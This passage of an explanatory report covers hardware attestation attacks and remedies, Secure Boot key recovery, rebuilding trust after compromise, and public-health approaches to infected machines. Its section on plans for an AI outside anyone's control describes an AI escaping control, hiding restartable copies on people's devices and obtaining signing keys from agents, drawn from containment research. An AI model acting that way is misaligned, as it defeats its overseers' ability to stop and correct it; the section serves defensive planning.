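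It is a poor answer if the machine's owner is the suspect. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that the technology lets one company run a chip, another secure it, and the customer control the data. But the company that runs the chip can open the case, and if the hospital has to trust it not to, the hospital still has much of the dependence it was trying to avoid. Chuang and colleagues call this a gap between what the makers designed the chips for and what customers use them for, since many applications rely on the chips precisely to avoid trusting the operator.

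Even an honest owner can't rule out every physical attack. KU Leuven lists data centre maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes, and says Battering RAM would leave no trace. Wombatech says it is unclear whether governments could compel cloud companies to attack their own customers this way. Customers also can't easily judge the risk. "We don't know where the hardware is," Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers behind WireTap and TEE.fail, told Wombatech.

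### One key, any number of machines

A relying party sees only a signed message about the server. Someone who has extracted the right key can write that message, copy in whatever nonce the relying party sends, and sign it on a laptop. They can do this for 500 servers as easily as for one, even if none of the servers exist. Forgery on this scale raises a compromised machine's chance of passing to nearly 100%, so a pass is almost no evidence that a machine is uncompromised.

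A careful relying party could notice that all 500 imaginary servers have the same chip number. Intel's certificate for the extracted key contains this number, and the forger can't change it without invalidating Intel's signature. Software that checks only whether the certificates lead back to Intel would accept all the servers, but software that keeps a list of chip numbers would flag the second one. A theft of Intel's root key would be much worse, because the thief could also invent chip numbers.

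The list doesn't help if a cloud company extracts the key from one of its own servers and sends reports in that server's name while the server runs something else. The reports would still give a correct chip number, and there would still be one server for each number.

### Revocation and replacement

A chip maker can revoke an extracted key only after someone identifies the chip it came from. Researchers report their own extractions, but a dishonest owner would not, and the server would keep working as before. Even after a report, revocation can be slow. Unmitigated Risk records that in 2022, Intel machines kept their trusted status for months after researchers disclosed flaws in them.

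Revoking one key also doesn't fix the underlying flaw. Every processor with the same memory encryption is vulnerable to the same attack, so the owner can extract another key from the next server. The manufacturer could revoke the keys of all these processors, but that would also cut off every honest customer who uses them. When browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, its customers could buy new ones elsewhere within days, but a cloud company can't replace a data center's processors that quickly.

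Most flaws in these systems are easier to repair. The maker issues new firmware, each updated machine gets new attestation keys, and relying parties start rejecting reports from the old version. This works only if the maker can change the faulty part and the attacker hasn't stolen a secret that survives the update. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers reached the same conclusion about their attack. A full repair would require a new processor design, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for one.

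NVIDIA burns a permanent identity key into each GPU during manufacture. If the key were stolen and NVIDIA had to revoke it, the GPU could still run computations but could never again prove that it was protecting a customer's data. None of the three attacks extracted such a key, and it may be harder to extract. Gu and colleagues say that probing a GPU's internal memory is difficult and likely to destroy the chip, because the memory is sealed in the same package.

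### Proof of custody

If extracting a machine's keys requires physical access, a customer can reduce the risk by finding out who has the machine. Ordinary attestation identifies the software and the chip but not the building or the owner. In September 2026, Sakurai, of the Japanese company Acompany, proposed a remedy called TEE Anchor.

An organisation collects the chip number of each of its processors and signs a certificate for each number with its own key. When the hospital receives an attestation report, it makes the usual checks, then looks for a certificate from the expected organisation for the chip number in the report. In Sakurai's tests, this added about five milliseconds.

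In this scheme, an attacker can extract the key from a home computer and forge perfect Intel reports, but these contain that computer's chip number. No reputable cloud company will have signed a certificate for that number, so the hospital rejects the reports. The organisation that signed a machine's certificate can also revoke it, without waiting for Intel or AMD, if the machine has been sold or tampered with.

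Several other schemes also identify the owner or location. The table follows Sakurai's comparison, which naturally favours TEE Anchor.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK keys | A cloud company registered with AMD | Covers only AMD, and seems closed to other organisations |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Covers only Intel |
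| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, through a separate security chip or a software version of one | Adds up to half a second and another component to attack |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Registration is expensive and can include a visit to the machine |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | The customer has to trust that organisation's physical security |

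*Proof of Cloud* (2025), which introduced Data Center Execution Assurance, predates the TEE.fail attack. Chuang and colleagues report that after the attack, several blockchain networks began checking whether a machine was in a secure location or had a processor on an approved list.

TEE Anchor protects well against an outsider who pretends to be a cloud company, but not against a dishonest cloud company, which would sign certificates for the processors it had tampered with. Sakurai states that the design does not cover attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, including through poor management or tampering before delivery. The certificate shows which organisation a processor belongs to, not where it is, so a stolen server keeps passing attestation until its owner reports it missing. The organisation must also protect an additional signing key, because anyone who stole it could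 certify any chip.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance offers better protection against a machine's owner because outsiders visit to help verify the machine. These visits cost money, however, and they cannot rule out a later attack unless the machine also has tamper-evident seals.

### Hardware from several makers

Most AI servers already contain chips from two makers, a CPU from Intel or AMD and a GPU from NVIDIA. This did not prevent the attack in TEE.fail, which needed only one extracted key because the researchers broke the Intel attestation and borrowed the NVIDIA one.

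Bicakci's suggestion to use processors from several makers works better if each processor runs the whole job. The hospital could send a question to one server with an Intel processor and another with an AMD processor, and accept an answer only if the two agree. An attacker would have to compromise both servers to falsify the answer. If each server has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that both are compromised is 0.25%.

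The effect on secrecy is the opposite. Both servers receive the patient's record, so an attacker who wants to read it needs only one of them. The chance of at least one compromise is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^2 = 9.75\%$$

which is almost twice the risk with a single server. The hospital could avoid this by splitting the data so that neither server can read it alone, but running a large language model that way is still far too slow for most uses.

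It is doubtful that Intel's and AMD's protections would fail independently, since KU Leuven's €50 device worked against both companies' servers and TEE.fail also affected both. Comparing answers from different chips is also difficult, because small differences in rounding can lead a model to choose different words. The companies would have to control these differences before they could treat a mismatch as a sign of tampering.

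### Public logs of permitted software

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes the hash of every software release for the service's servers in a transparency log. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers whose attestation matches a release in the log can read it. Outside researchers can download the releases and look for hidden ways of storing or copying people's data.

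The log is meant to stop a company from secretly changing its software for some users. If Apple installed a special version on one server, it would have to publish that version or phones would not use the server. An ordinary attestation check doesn't prevent secret changes, since the company that writes the software can also approve its hash.

But the log does not protect against a stolen attestation key. Someone with a server's key could falsely claim to be running a release that is already in the log, so there would be no new entry for researchers to find.

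Apple also defends against this case by inspecting components before the servers go into use and by hiding the user's identity from the system that assigns requests to servers. An attacker who controlled a few servers would receive a roughly random selection of requests and could not easily pick out a particular politician's. A cloud company that rents a whole server to one hospital can't offer this protection, because everyone involved knows whose records are on it.

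Apple also makes the chips, certifies their keys, writes the software and runs the data centres. The log makes it harder for Apple to deceive users through software, but it gives customers who suspect Apple itself much less protection against deception through hardware.

### Attested claims about models

Property attestation extends the same idea from software to claims about a model, such as which data it was trained on or how well it did on a test. If a protected machine runs the test and signs the result, a developer would also have to defeat the hardware to claim a false score.

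PAL*M, a system by Chantasantitam and colleagues, does this for large language models. Training programs read enormous datasets in random order from disks that the attacker may control, so the system hashes each record as the program uses it and combines the hashes in a way that gives the same final value in any order. A regulator can compare that value with the one for an approved dataset without seeing the data. The extra work slowed common operations by less than 11%. In *CACTEE*, Akkus and Rimac (2026) propose similar certificates that could also cover where a computation took place and how much energy it used.

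The hospital could use such a certificate to confirm a minimum score on a medical test, which would fill a gap in signed model records. But the company that makes the claim benefits from a good score and may also own the machine. Chantasantitam and colleagues used a mathematical verification tool to confirm that their protocol is secure, assuming that nobody attaches a device to the memory connection or physically swaps the GPU. TEE.fail carries out the first of these attacks for less than $1,000. The certificates would be more convincing if an independent laboratory owned the machine.

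### Verifying agreements about AI

Some researchers have proposed using chips to verify international agreements on AI. If two countries agreed not to train models above a certain size, for example, their AI chips could sign records of the work they do, and each country could check the other's records without seeing its code or data. This is the hardest case for attestation because the country being checked owns the machines, employs expert engineers and can keep inspectors out of the building for years. It would be an OC5 attacker on RAND's scale, while TEE.fail used an OC1 budget.

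If the keys leaked, a country could train a forbidden model and sign records of permitted work. It could also fake a chip's location. Some proposals would have a trusted server send the chip a challenge and time the signed answer, since no signal travels faster than light. A quick answer proves that the key is nearby, but it proves that the chip is nearby only if the key has never left the chip. A country with an extracted key could move the chip somewhere else and leave a cheap computer at the registered address to answer the challenges.

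A leak would also cast doubt on genuine records. Once the leak was known, neither side could tell genuine records from forged ones, except perhaps those it had received before anyone could have extracted the key. A country caught by a genuine record could claim that its rival had forged it.

The effort needed to cheat would depend on how the agreement handled keys. If inspectors accepted any genuine chip, one extracted key would be enough. If they kept a register of chip numbers, a country would have to extract 1,000 keys to hide the work of 1,000 chips. At WireTap's 45 minutes per key, that would take 750 hours, or about a month of continuous work with one device and three days with ten. Neither would be an obstacle for a government. However, these figures come from a CPU, and a GPU's key could take far longer to extract or resist extraction altogether.

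Inspectors could respond by checking a random sample of chips for signs of tampering. If a country has opened 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them:

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{300} \approx 95\%$$

Inspectors who rely on signed records from chips would need to know if a key had been extracted. A seal on each chip that broke when someone opened the server might reveal this, but the Battering RAM attack leaves no trace on an ordinary server. Evidence that doesn't depend on the chips' keys would still be usable after a leak. Inspectors could count the chips, compare purchase records with deliveries, measure a data centre's electricity use, or repeat part of a declared training run on their own machines. These methods are more intrusive, and countries may find them harder to accept than signed records.

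## Rebuilding trust when many machines are suspect

When a key leaks, somebody has to replace it on every machine that relies on it, and an intruder may already control some of those machines. Few organisations have done this on a large scale. The best-documented case is Secure Boot, the start-up check that most PCs and many servers use. Microsoft and the hardware makers have had to deal with leaked keys, signed programs with security holes, and expiring certificates, and each repair has taken years.

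### The keys behind Secure Boot

Secure Boot keeps its keys in a computer's firmware, the built-in software that runs before the operating system. Microsoft (2025) describes a hierarchy with four parts:

- The platform key usually belongs to the hardware maker. Whoever holds its secret half can change everything below it.
- Key enrolment keys let their holders edit the two lists below. One of these keys belongs to Microsoft.
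- The allowed list contains the certificates whose signatures the firmware accepts.
- The forbidden list contains revoked certificates and programs.

Windows machines have carried the same set of Microsoft certificates since Secure Boot arrived with Windows 8, so a problem with one certificate affects nearly every machine.

### Test keys in finished products

In July 2024, the firmware security company Binarly disclosed that hundreds of products had shipped with platform keys meant only for testing, a problem it called PKfail. Most of the keys came from American Megatrends (AMI), which writes firmware that many hardware makers adapt. AMI shared test keys with its customers and expected the customers to replace them with their own. Many of the certificates had "DO NOT TRUST" in their names. CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024), an advisory from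 a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, notes that no automatic check kept such keys out of finished products.

At least one of the secret keys was public. An employee of a firmware developer had apparently posted it on GitHub, in a file protected by a four-character password. An attacker with this key and access to an affected machine could add their own key to the allowed list, and the firmware would then accept their malware at start-up.

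Binarly searched tens of thousands of firmware files from the previous decade and found test keys in more than 10% of them, and in 8% of those from the last four years. It found 22 different test keys in almost 900 device models. The oldest affected file dated from May 2012 and the newest from June 2024.

*PKfail Two Months Later* (Pagani, 2024) reports that people uploaded 10,095 different firmware files to Binarly's free scanner, and 791 of them (7.8%) contained a test key. (Pagani gives 8.5% because he divides by the number of files without a test key instead of the total.) The key from GitHub was in 230 of the 791. Affected devices included medical equipment, cash machines and voting machines. These counts don't show how many machines are at risk, because one firmware file may be used in a few prototypes or a million laptops.

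Sixty-one of the uploaded files contained a test key that Insyde, another firmware company, had created in 2011. Some of these files also contained the certificates that Microsoft issued in 2023 to replace its old ones. The makers of those files had updated the lower levels of the hierarchy but left the test key at the top.

Some owners could repair the fault with a firmware update. Supermicro, for example, said its latest versions no longer had the problem. Intel replied that it had stopped supporting the affected products, so their owners needed another remedy, such as a tool from Microsoft and its partners that replaces the platform key. CERT/CC warns that malware installed through PKfail may survive even if the operating system is reinstalled, and that most security software can't inspect firmware.

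A leaked key one level further down can be even harder to replace. Intel's Boot Guard checks the firmware itself against a key whose hash the manufacturer fuses into the hardware. Binarly (2025) notes that this hash is hard to change afterwards, so an owner who wants a different key may need a new machine.

### BlackLotus and the forbidden list

BlackLotus, start-up malware that criminals had been selling since 2022, bypassed Secure Boot without a stolen key. It used an old version of Windows' boot manager, the program that starts the operating system. That version had a known flaw and a genuine Microsoft signature. Microsoft had released a corrected version in January 2022 but had not added the old one to Secure Boot's list of forbidden software, so fully updated PCs still accepted it.

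Microsoft had issued many flawed boot managers over the years, and the forbidden list has little room. It typically has 32 kilobytes of the firmware's storage, and each program's entry takes 48 bytes, so it holds at most about 680 programs. In 2020, the response to BootHole, a flaw in a boot loader used by most Linux systems, added about 150 programs and three certificates, which filled almost a third of the space.

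Revoking a certificate takes only one entry and blocks everything signed under it. A minimum version number also saves space, since it blocks all earlier versions of a program at once, much as The Update Framework's version numbers do. Microsoft decided to revoke the certificate behind its old boot managers. But it had signed the current ones with the same certificate, so each machine had to go through the steps in the right order:

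1. Add Microsoft's new certificate to the allowed list.
2. Install a boot manager signed under the new certificate.
3. Put the old certificate on the forbidden list.

If the last step were applied first, the machine would reject its own operating system. Even when the steps are applied in the right order, the change disables installation discs, recovery drives and backups that rely on an old boot manager, so an owner who hasn't replaced them may have no way to repair the machine. The forbidden list is in the firmware, so erasing the disk doesn't undo the revocation.

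Microsoft released the changes in May 2023 but left them switched off. It planned several stages and said it would not make the revocation compulsory before January 2026. This gave administrators time to test, but left machines exposed to a known attack for years unless their owners acted sooner.

A smaller revocation in August 2024 showed why Microsoft was cautious. Microsoft blocked old versions of the Linux boot loader on Windows PCs. It meant to exempt PCs that also ran Linux but failed to recognise some of them, and Linux would no longer start on those machines. Their owners had to switch Secure Boot off to repair them. If a revocation sent to a billion PCs stopped only 0.1% of them from starting, people would have to repair a million machines by hand.

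### Replacing the 2011 certificates

Microsoft issued its original Secure Boot certificates in 2011, and they expired in 2026.

| Certificate | Expiry date | What it signs | What a machine without the replacement misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA 2011 | June 24 | Changes to the allowed and forbidden lists | New revocations |
| Microsoft UEFI CA 2011 | June 27 | Start-up software from other companies | Software signed only under the new certificates |
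| Microsoft Windows Production PCA 2011 | October 19 | The Windows boot manager | Fixes to the boot manager |

Machines with only the old certificates still start, because firmware normally ignores expiry dates. Expiry therefore doesn't block the old boot managers that BlackLotus used, and blocking them requires an entry on the forbidden list. Microsoft says machines without the new certificates are in a "degraded security state", according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026). If somebody discovers another bootkit like BlackLotus, these machines won't receive the revocation.

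More than a billion devices depend on these certificates, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Microsoft began replacing them in 2024, and almost all PCs shipped in 2025 already had the new ones, as Petri's *Microsoft Refreshes Secure Boot Root of Trust Ahead of 2026 Certificate Expirations* reports. Just before the first deadline, Microsoft extended the automatic update to most supported PCs. Windows Latest's *Microsoft* (2026) says that a "meaningful number" of PCs still lacked the new certificates when the deadline passed. Microsoft does not seem to have published the share of machines it has updated.

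Some machines may never get the new certificates. TechRadar's *Microsoft's Secure Boot replacements could be bad news for Windows 10 users* put Windows 10 at 36% of Windows PCs in January 2026 and reported that only Windows 10 PCs with extended support would receive the certificates. The hardware maker also has to cooperate, because its platform key controls who can hold the keys below it. Collins (2026), in *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked*, reports that Microsoft withheld the update from some devices where it failed, and that older machines without updates from their maker may be unable to install it.

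Microsoft sent the certificates only to kinds of machine on which earlier installations had succeeded, according to Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Secure Boot update released to all, hours ahead of expiry* (2026). It could have gone faster by accepting more failures. One risk is that changes to the firmware can lock people out of their files. BitLocker, Windows' disk encryption, releases its key automatically only if the start-up measurements are as expected. Otherwise, the user must enter a recovery key. A faulty firmware update from HP in 2026 left some PCs stuck in this recovery process.

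AI servers face a similar problem. In May 2026, Microsoft published separate instructions for confidential virtual machines, which use trusted execution environments. New certificates can change a server's start-up measurements, so the hospital would have to approve the new values beforehand, or its checks would reject a server that had not been compromised.

Microsoft had known the expiry dates for 15 years, and nobody was trying to obstruct the replacement. If someone had stolen its key enrolment key, Microsoft would have had to make similar changes on the same machines within days or weeks, while the thief could also sign changes.

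### Plans for an AI outside anyone's control

Researchers have begun to plan for an AI that escapes human control and resists attempts to stop it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) concentrates on catastrophic cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly but still possible. It distinguishes accidents, such as automated systems that trigger one another, from deliberate resistance by an AI. For accidents, it recommends automatic cut-offs that are easy to reset, like the halts in share trading when prices fall too fast. If a cut-off mechanism is compromised, the systems should disconnect.

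He proposes three levels of containment for an AI that resists. Responders would start with measures that affect at most one data centre. If these failed, they would restrict networks and shut down groups of data centres. As a last resort, they would shut down power and other critical infrastructure. They should move up a level only when the AI threatens to do at least as much damage as the next level's measures would. Cutting electricity could harm billions of people, so the highest level would make sense only if humanity were about to lose control permanently.

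Gruetzemacher insists that responders must remove the threat before lifting any restrictions. An AI might hide copies of itself on people's devices, along with a small program that reads the news and restarts the AI once the restrictions end. He acknowledges that a copy spread across many devices might run very slowly.

To restore systems, he suggests running them in a limited "safe mode" until responders have verified them, and requiring two people to authenticate in person before a power plant restarts. Replacing the network and computing hardware would give nearly complete confidence that the AI was gone, but he thinks it unlikely that anyone would do this unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's existence. Manufacturers ship roughly 250 million PCs a year, so replacing a billion would take about four years, and the factories would need trustworthy computers before they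 could start.

The plan's main weakness is that responders must verify that the threat is gone before lifting each restriction, but Gruetzemacher leaves verification out of his framework, a limitation he acknowledges. Some of his safeguards also depend on the keys that an attacker would most want. For example, he proposes robots that stop working unless people regularly send them a signed authorisation. This safeguard would fail if the AI obtained the signing key, as agents did at OpenAI's package store in July 2026.

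Michael Vermeer of RAND examined ways to stop a rogue AI worldwide in a 2025 paper. According to Gruetzemacher, he considered three:

- Shutting down the internet, although he describes a complete global shutdown as particularly difficult.
- Disabling electronics with an electromagnetic pulse from high-altitude nuclear explosions.
- Releasing specialised AI programs. One kind would hunt down and delete the rogue AI, and another, "digital vermin", would multiply quickly and compete with it for computing power.

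Vermeer is unsure whether digital vermin could compete effectively. Gruetzemacher thinks a program hunting an AI would probably have to be as unconstrained as the AI, so owners might then have a second program they couldn't trust on their machines. He would use such programs after containment, to find what was left of the AI, because they can't immediately cut its access to power or networks.

All three are ways to stop an AI, and owners would still have to restore their machines afterwards. An electromagnetic pulse would add to that work, because owners would have to replace damaged electronics even in machines the AI had never reached.

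Neither man's proposals have been tried against a rogue AI, but some parts have more supporting evidence than others. Stock exchanges and nuclear reactors have used automatic cut-offs for decades, though against accidents rather than an opponent that adapts. A US nuclear test in 1962 disrupted street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, so a pulse can affect electrical equipment at long range. The hunting programs are hypothetical. Gruetzemacher's framework relies mostly on analogy, and he says it needs much more work before anyone could use it.

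### An order of recovery

Suppose an intruder has controlled the build platform and release accounts of the company behind the hospital's assistant for an unknown length of time. The company disconnects the affected systems and has to decide what to repair first. A workable order follows from the rule that each step may depend only on what the company has already checked or replaced.

1. **Find a verifier outside the suspected systems.** This could be a security firm that brings its own computers and has never installed the company's software. A compromised machine can report that it and its neighbours are clean, and every later decision would then rest on a false report.
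2. **Preserve the logs.** The verifier copies logs and disks to storage that the company's systems can't alter. Rebuilding destroys this evidence, and the company needs it to work out when the intrusion began and which releases to distrust. The intruder may have edited logs on the company's own machines, so copies held by customers or public transparency logs are especially useful.
3. **Issue new root keys offline.** Several people create the keys on new devices that have never been connected to a network. The operators of the internet's domain name system hold ceremonies like this about four times a year to use their root key, with outside witnesses. The new keys have to come before the new systems, because an intruder who still has a working old key could log in to a rebuilt server as an administrator.
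4. **Rebuild the build systems.** The company installs them on clean machines from copies that the verifier has checked. If it signed software before doing this, it might sign the intruder's malware, as SolarWinds did.
5. **Rebuild the software and sign it again.** Putting a new signature on an old file would only vouch for whatever the intruder had added. The company has to build each program again from source code that somebody has reviewed.
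6. **Reinstall the machines.** They need the new software and the new public keys, so this can't come earlier. Technicians should check the firmware before the operating system, because start-up malware could survive the reinstallation or alter the new system as it loads.
7. **Restore the data last.** Documents and databases can carry malware or hidden instructions. A reinstalled machine can scan them before using them, while a compromised one could alter them again.

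This order doesn't fully work for model files. The company can rebuild a program in an hour, but retraining a model may take months and would not normally produce identical weights. It is more practical to compare the model's hash with one recorded before the intrusion, perhaps in a signed manifest that a customer has kept. If the intrusion may have begun before training finished, no such hash would help, and the company would have to test the model for hidden faults or go back to an earlier model.

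The company also has to decide when its customers should stop accepting the old keys. Secure Boot shows the danger of removing an old key before the new one works. But while a machine accepts both, anyone who stole the old key can still use it. The company can install only the new key on machines it wipes, and limit the overlap to machines still waiting to be wiped.

### Keeping clean machines clean

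Reinstalled machines need a separate network. Suppose a company has 1,000 compromised machines and can reinstall 100 a day. If it reconnects them to the old network and intruders retake 20% of the clean ones each day, the number of clean machines will never exceed 500, because at that point the intruders retake 100 a day, as many as the company reinstalls. On a separate network with no reinfection, the company would finish in ten days.

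AI agents make the last step harder because they keep notes, instructions and settings between tasks. Matsuoka (2026) warns in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that restoring an agent from an ordinary backup may bring back a hidden malicious instruction. Replacing only the model doesn't help if the instruction is in the agent's memory or one of its skills. The company should list every place where its agents store anything lasting, and rebuild each one from material whose origin it can trace. If it can't tell who wrote a memory, deleting it is safer, although the agent may then forget something useful about a patient's preferences.

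The order of repairs doesn't determine which organisations should come first. In a wider catastrophe, Gruetzemacher would give priority to government, digital infrastructure, financial institutions and supply chains. The hospital can't wait for all seven steps to be finished before it treats patients, but it could work on paper for some days or use a few new computers that never connect to the old network.

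### When the checking tools are suspect too

Most people would look for malware with a program downloaded through the normal update channel. An attacker who controls that channel can supply a scanner that reports every machine as clean. Downloading a second scanner the same way doesn't help, and neither does checking its signature with a public key that came through the same channel.

Windows will face a harmless version of this problem in 2027, when the certificates it uses to verify Microsoft's update servers expire. According to Help Net Security's *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* (2026), a PC that hasn't received the replacements by then will lose access to Windows Update, and so can't get them there. Its owner can still download the update from Microsoft's online catalogue, which provides a second route to the machine. But the catalogue also belongs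 to Microsoft, so it would be much less useful if an attacker had compromised the company.

An offline copy gives the owner a starting point that a current attacker can't alter. The hospital's safe might hold a disc with an operating system, a scanner and a list of hashes. The disc has to predate the intrusion, so it helps to keep several from different years. Old software has known security holes, so staff should use the disc only on a computer with no network connection.

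Even clean source code may not produce a clean scanner, because a compiler has to turn it into a program the machine can run. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserts a backdoor whenever it compiles a computer's login program. When it compiles a new version of itself, it adds the code that lets the new version do the same. The attacker can then remove every trace from the compiler's source code, so anyone who reads it will find nothing wrong. Rebuilding the compiler doesn't help, because the only program available to compile it is the compromised one.

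David Wheeler developed a test for this, called diverse double-compiling. It needs the suspect compiler, its source code and a second compiler from an independent source:

1. The tester compiles the source code with the second compiler. The result should behave like the suspect compiler, although its machine instructions will differ.
2. The tester uses that result to compile the same source code again.
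3. The tester compares the final file with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and was built from this source code, the two files should be identical, because each is the output of a compiler that follows the same source code and received the same input. If the suspect compiler contains Thompson's trap, the files will differ, because the trap is in neither the source code nor the second compiler. The second compiler can have other faults, as long as they don't affect this test. In his 2009 dissertation, Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including GCC, which builds much Linux software, and a small compiler with a deliberate trap, which the test exposed.

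The method fails if both compilers contain the same trap. It also requires compilers that always produce the same output from the same input, and it can't detect a backdoor written openly into the source code. Model files have no comparable test. Training a model twice usually gives different weights, and if the training data are poisoned, a second run may reproduce the fault.

Another approach is to start with a program so small that a person can check it by hand. In 2023, the developers of Guix, a Linux system, showed that they could build its software from a 357-byte program in a long series of steps. They still needed an existing operating system to run those steps, so the method reduced the amount of software they had to trust but did not eliminate it.

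These tests also have to run on a computer, and a suspect one might falsify the results. The company could buy a few machines from different makers in ordinary shops, so that an attacker couldn't know in advance which to tamper with. New machines may still be insecure, since the PKfail machines left the factory with test keys. Binarly's scanner can check a copy of a machine's firmware on a separate computer, but if the suspect machine makes the copy, it could substitute a clean file. A technician can avoid this by reading the firmware chip directly with a separate device.

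The company's customers also need a way to get its new public key without relying on its website. Representatives of a few hospitals could collect the key's hash in person from people they already know, then compare their copies. Other customers could look up the hash in print. The time-stamping company Surety began publishing a hash of its records in the *New York Times* in 1995, and an attacker would find it very hard to alter the copies already in libraries.

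## Public health as a model for responding to compromised machines

Several security researchers have proposed borrowing the methods of public health to deal with compromised machines. A company that discovers an intruder can hire experts and rebuild its systems, but millions of other owners never find out that their computer, router or camera is compromised, and the machine may go on attacking other people's systems. Infectious disease presents a similar problem, since people who don't seek treatment can infect others.

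### Charney's health certificates

In October 2010, Scott Charney, who ran Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing group, proposed checking the health of home computers before giving them full access to the internet. He was mainly worried about botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. According to Route Fifty's *Can a public health approach cure the Internet?*, each computer would present a health certificate from a trusted authority confirming that it had suitable settings, a firewall and antivirus software, and no known malware. If a computer failed, its owner would have to clean it before getting full access.

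A health certificate is a signed report on a machine's condition, unlike an ordinary certificate, which ties a public key to a name, so it depends on remote attestation. A program on the computer would look for missing updates and malware, but malware there could falsify the results. *Microsoft Proposes 'Health Certificates' For Internet Access* (Fisher, 2010) reports that Charney's position paper suggested preventing this with a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system, and a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that can sign a record of the software that loaded. The internet provider could then verify that the genuine checking program had produced the certificate. This protection fails if attackers can forge attestation reports, for example by using a key extracted from one computer to sign for a whole botnet.

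Charney had earlier suggested that internet providers scan their customers' machines and quarantine the infected ones. In a speech in February 2011, transcribed as *Scott Charney* (2011), he explained why he had changed his mind. Customers might not want a scan, providers would carry most of the burden, and a quarantined computer might be someone's only way to call an ambulance. He now wanted any organisation to be able to ask for a certificate, and owners to decide whether to show one. For example, a bank might let a customer without a certificate log in but limit transfers to $2,000.

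The new version was easier to accept but less like public health. It protects the bank and its customers, but an infected computer whose owner never uses such a bank can keep sending spam.

### The economic argument

In *Doctrine for Cybersecurity* (2011), Mulligan and Schneider argue that earlier approaches, including prevention and the threat of punishment, had failed. They propose treating cybersecurity as a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it and doesn't run out as more people use it. In *A Doctrinal Thesis* (2011), they give this approach the goals of producing security and managing the insecurity that remains.

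Dykstra and Yurcik (2026), in *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity*, explain why markets provide too little cybersecurity. Suppose that cleaning an infected camera would cost its owner $30 of effort and save strangers $100 in damage. If the camera still works, the owner gains almost nothing from cleaning it and will probably leave it infected. Companies also stop spending on security once the cost exceeds their own benefit, even if more spending would benefit other companies.

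Dykstra and Yurcik conclude that the US government needs to create a national Cyber Public Health System to set definitions, collect data, fund research and coordinate responses. They model it on the American public health system, which they credit with 25 of the 30 years added to life expectancy since 1900.

Mulligan and Schneider make a good case that people underinvest in security, but this doesn't establish that a new federal system is the best remedy. A government could instead make manufacturers liable for insecure products, or pay internet providers to help infected customers. Security spending can also harm others. If a bank's better defences lead attackers to target a hospital instead, the public may be no safer. *A Legal Framework for Cybersecurity*, Mulligan and Schneider's slides, includes the principle that insecurity can be moved around. Researchers would need figures for the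 whole population to tell whether attacks had fallen or merely moved.

### Counting cases

Adam Shostack of the CyberGreen Institute wants to measure incidence, the number of new cases in a population over a given period, and prevalence, which includes machines that nobody has cleaned up. Shostack's *Cybersecurity Public Health* describes a security company's report in which manufacturers made up 16% of the organisations that asked for emergency help. The report doesn't give manufacturers' share of the company's customers. If it is 32%, they seem to be doing well, but if it is 8%, they are doing badly.

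Shostack proposes a Bureau of Cyber Public Health Statistics to collect data on compromised machines. A neutral body would help because Microsoft might want to play down malware, while antivirus companies might want to exaggerate it. The bureau would first have to decide whether to count computers, light bulbs, email accounts or something else. Counting is also harder because most homes put several devices behind one internet address.

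The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit group, already sends network operators daily lists of compromised machines. But the lists don't show what share of a population is compromised, and they can miss most compromised machines. On one provider's network, researchers' sensors detected about 150 infected addresses a day, roughly ten times as many as Shadowserver reported.

### Testing

Corporate Windows networks had already used health certificates for years before Charney's proposal, to check antivirus updates and other settings (Gutmann, 2010, *Computer "health certificate" plan*). This is relatively easy when one company owns the machines and sets the rules. For the public's computers, some institution would have to define a healthy machine and decide whose tests to accept.

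A test can also be based on how a machine behaves toward other machines. Shadowserver detects infected machines partly by running decoy computers and recording which addresses attack them. This doesn't require the suspect machine to report on itself, but it misses malware that doesn't contact the decoys. An intruder who copies a signing key and leaves may never do so.

False alarms matter more when a failed test leads to quarantine. Suppose a country tests 10 million machines, of which 1% are infected. If the test catches 90% of infected machines and wrongly fails 1% of clean ones, it would flag 90,000 infected machines and 99,000 clean ones. More than half of the quarantined machines would be clean, and their owners would have nothing to repair.

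### Tracing contacts

Vint Cerf's *Take Two Aspirin and Call Me in the Morning* considers a form of contact tracing for computers. A computer would keep a list of every address it has contacted, and a service would compare that list with known dangerous sites. Cerf recognises that the list would reveal a great deal about the computer's owner, and he asks who would oversee the people running the service.

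Investigators have already done something similar on a smaller scale. Fox-IT used DigiNotar's records to find the addresses that had encountered the false Google certificate. After a malicious software release, a company can search its inventory for machines that installed the affected version. It can look up which version to search for in public databases of security advisories, but only the company knows what it installed. Many companies would need better inventories to do this quickly.

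### Quarantine in a field test

The best evidence on quarantine comes from *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019), a study of Mirai conducted with a medium-sized European internet provider. Mirai is malware that takes over poorly secured devices such as cameras and routers. More than 87% of the infected addresses found worldwide were on consumer broadband networks, so internet providers are well placed to reach the owners.

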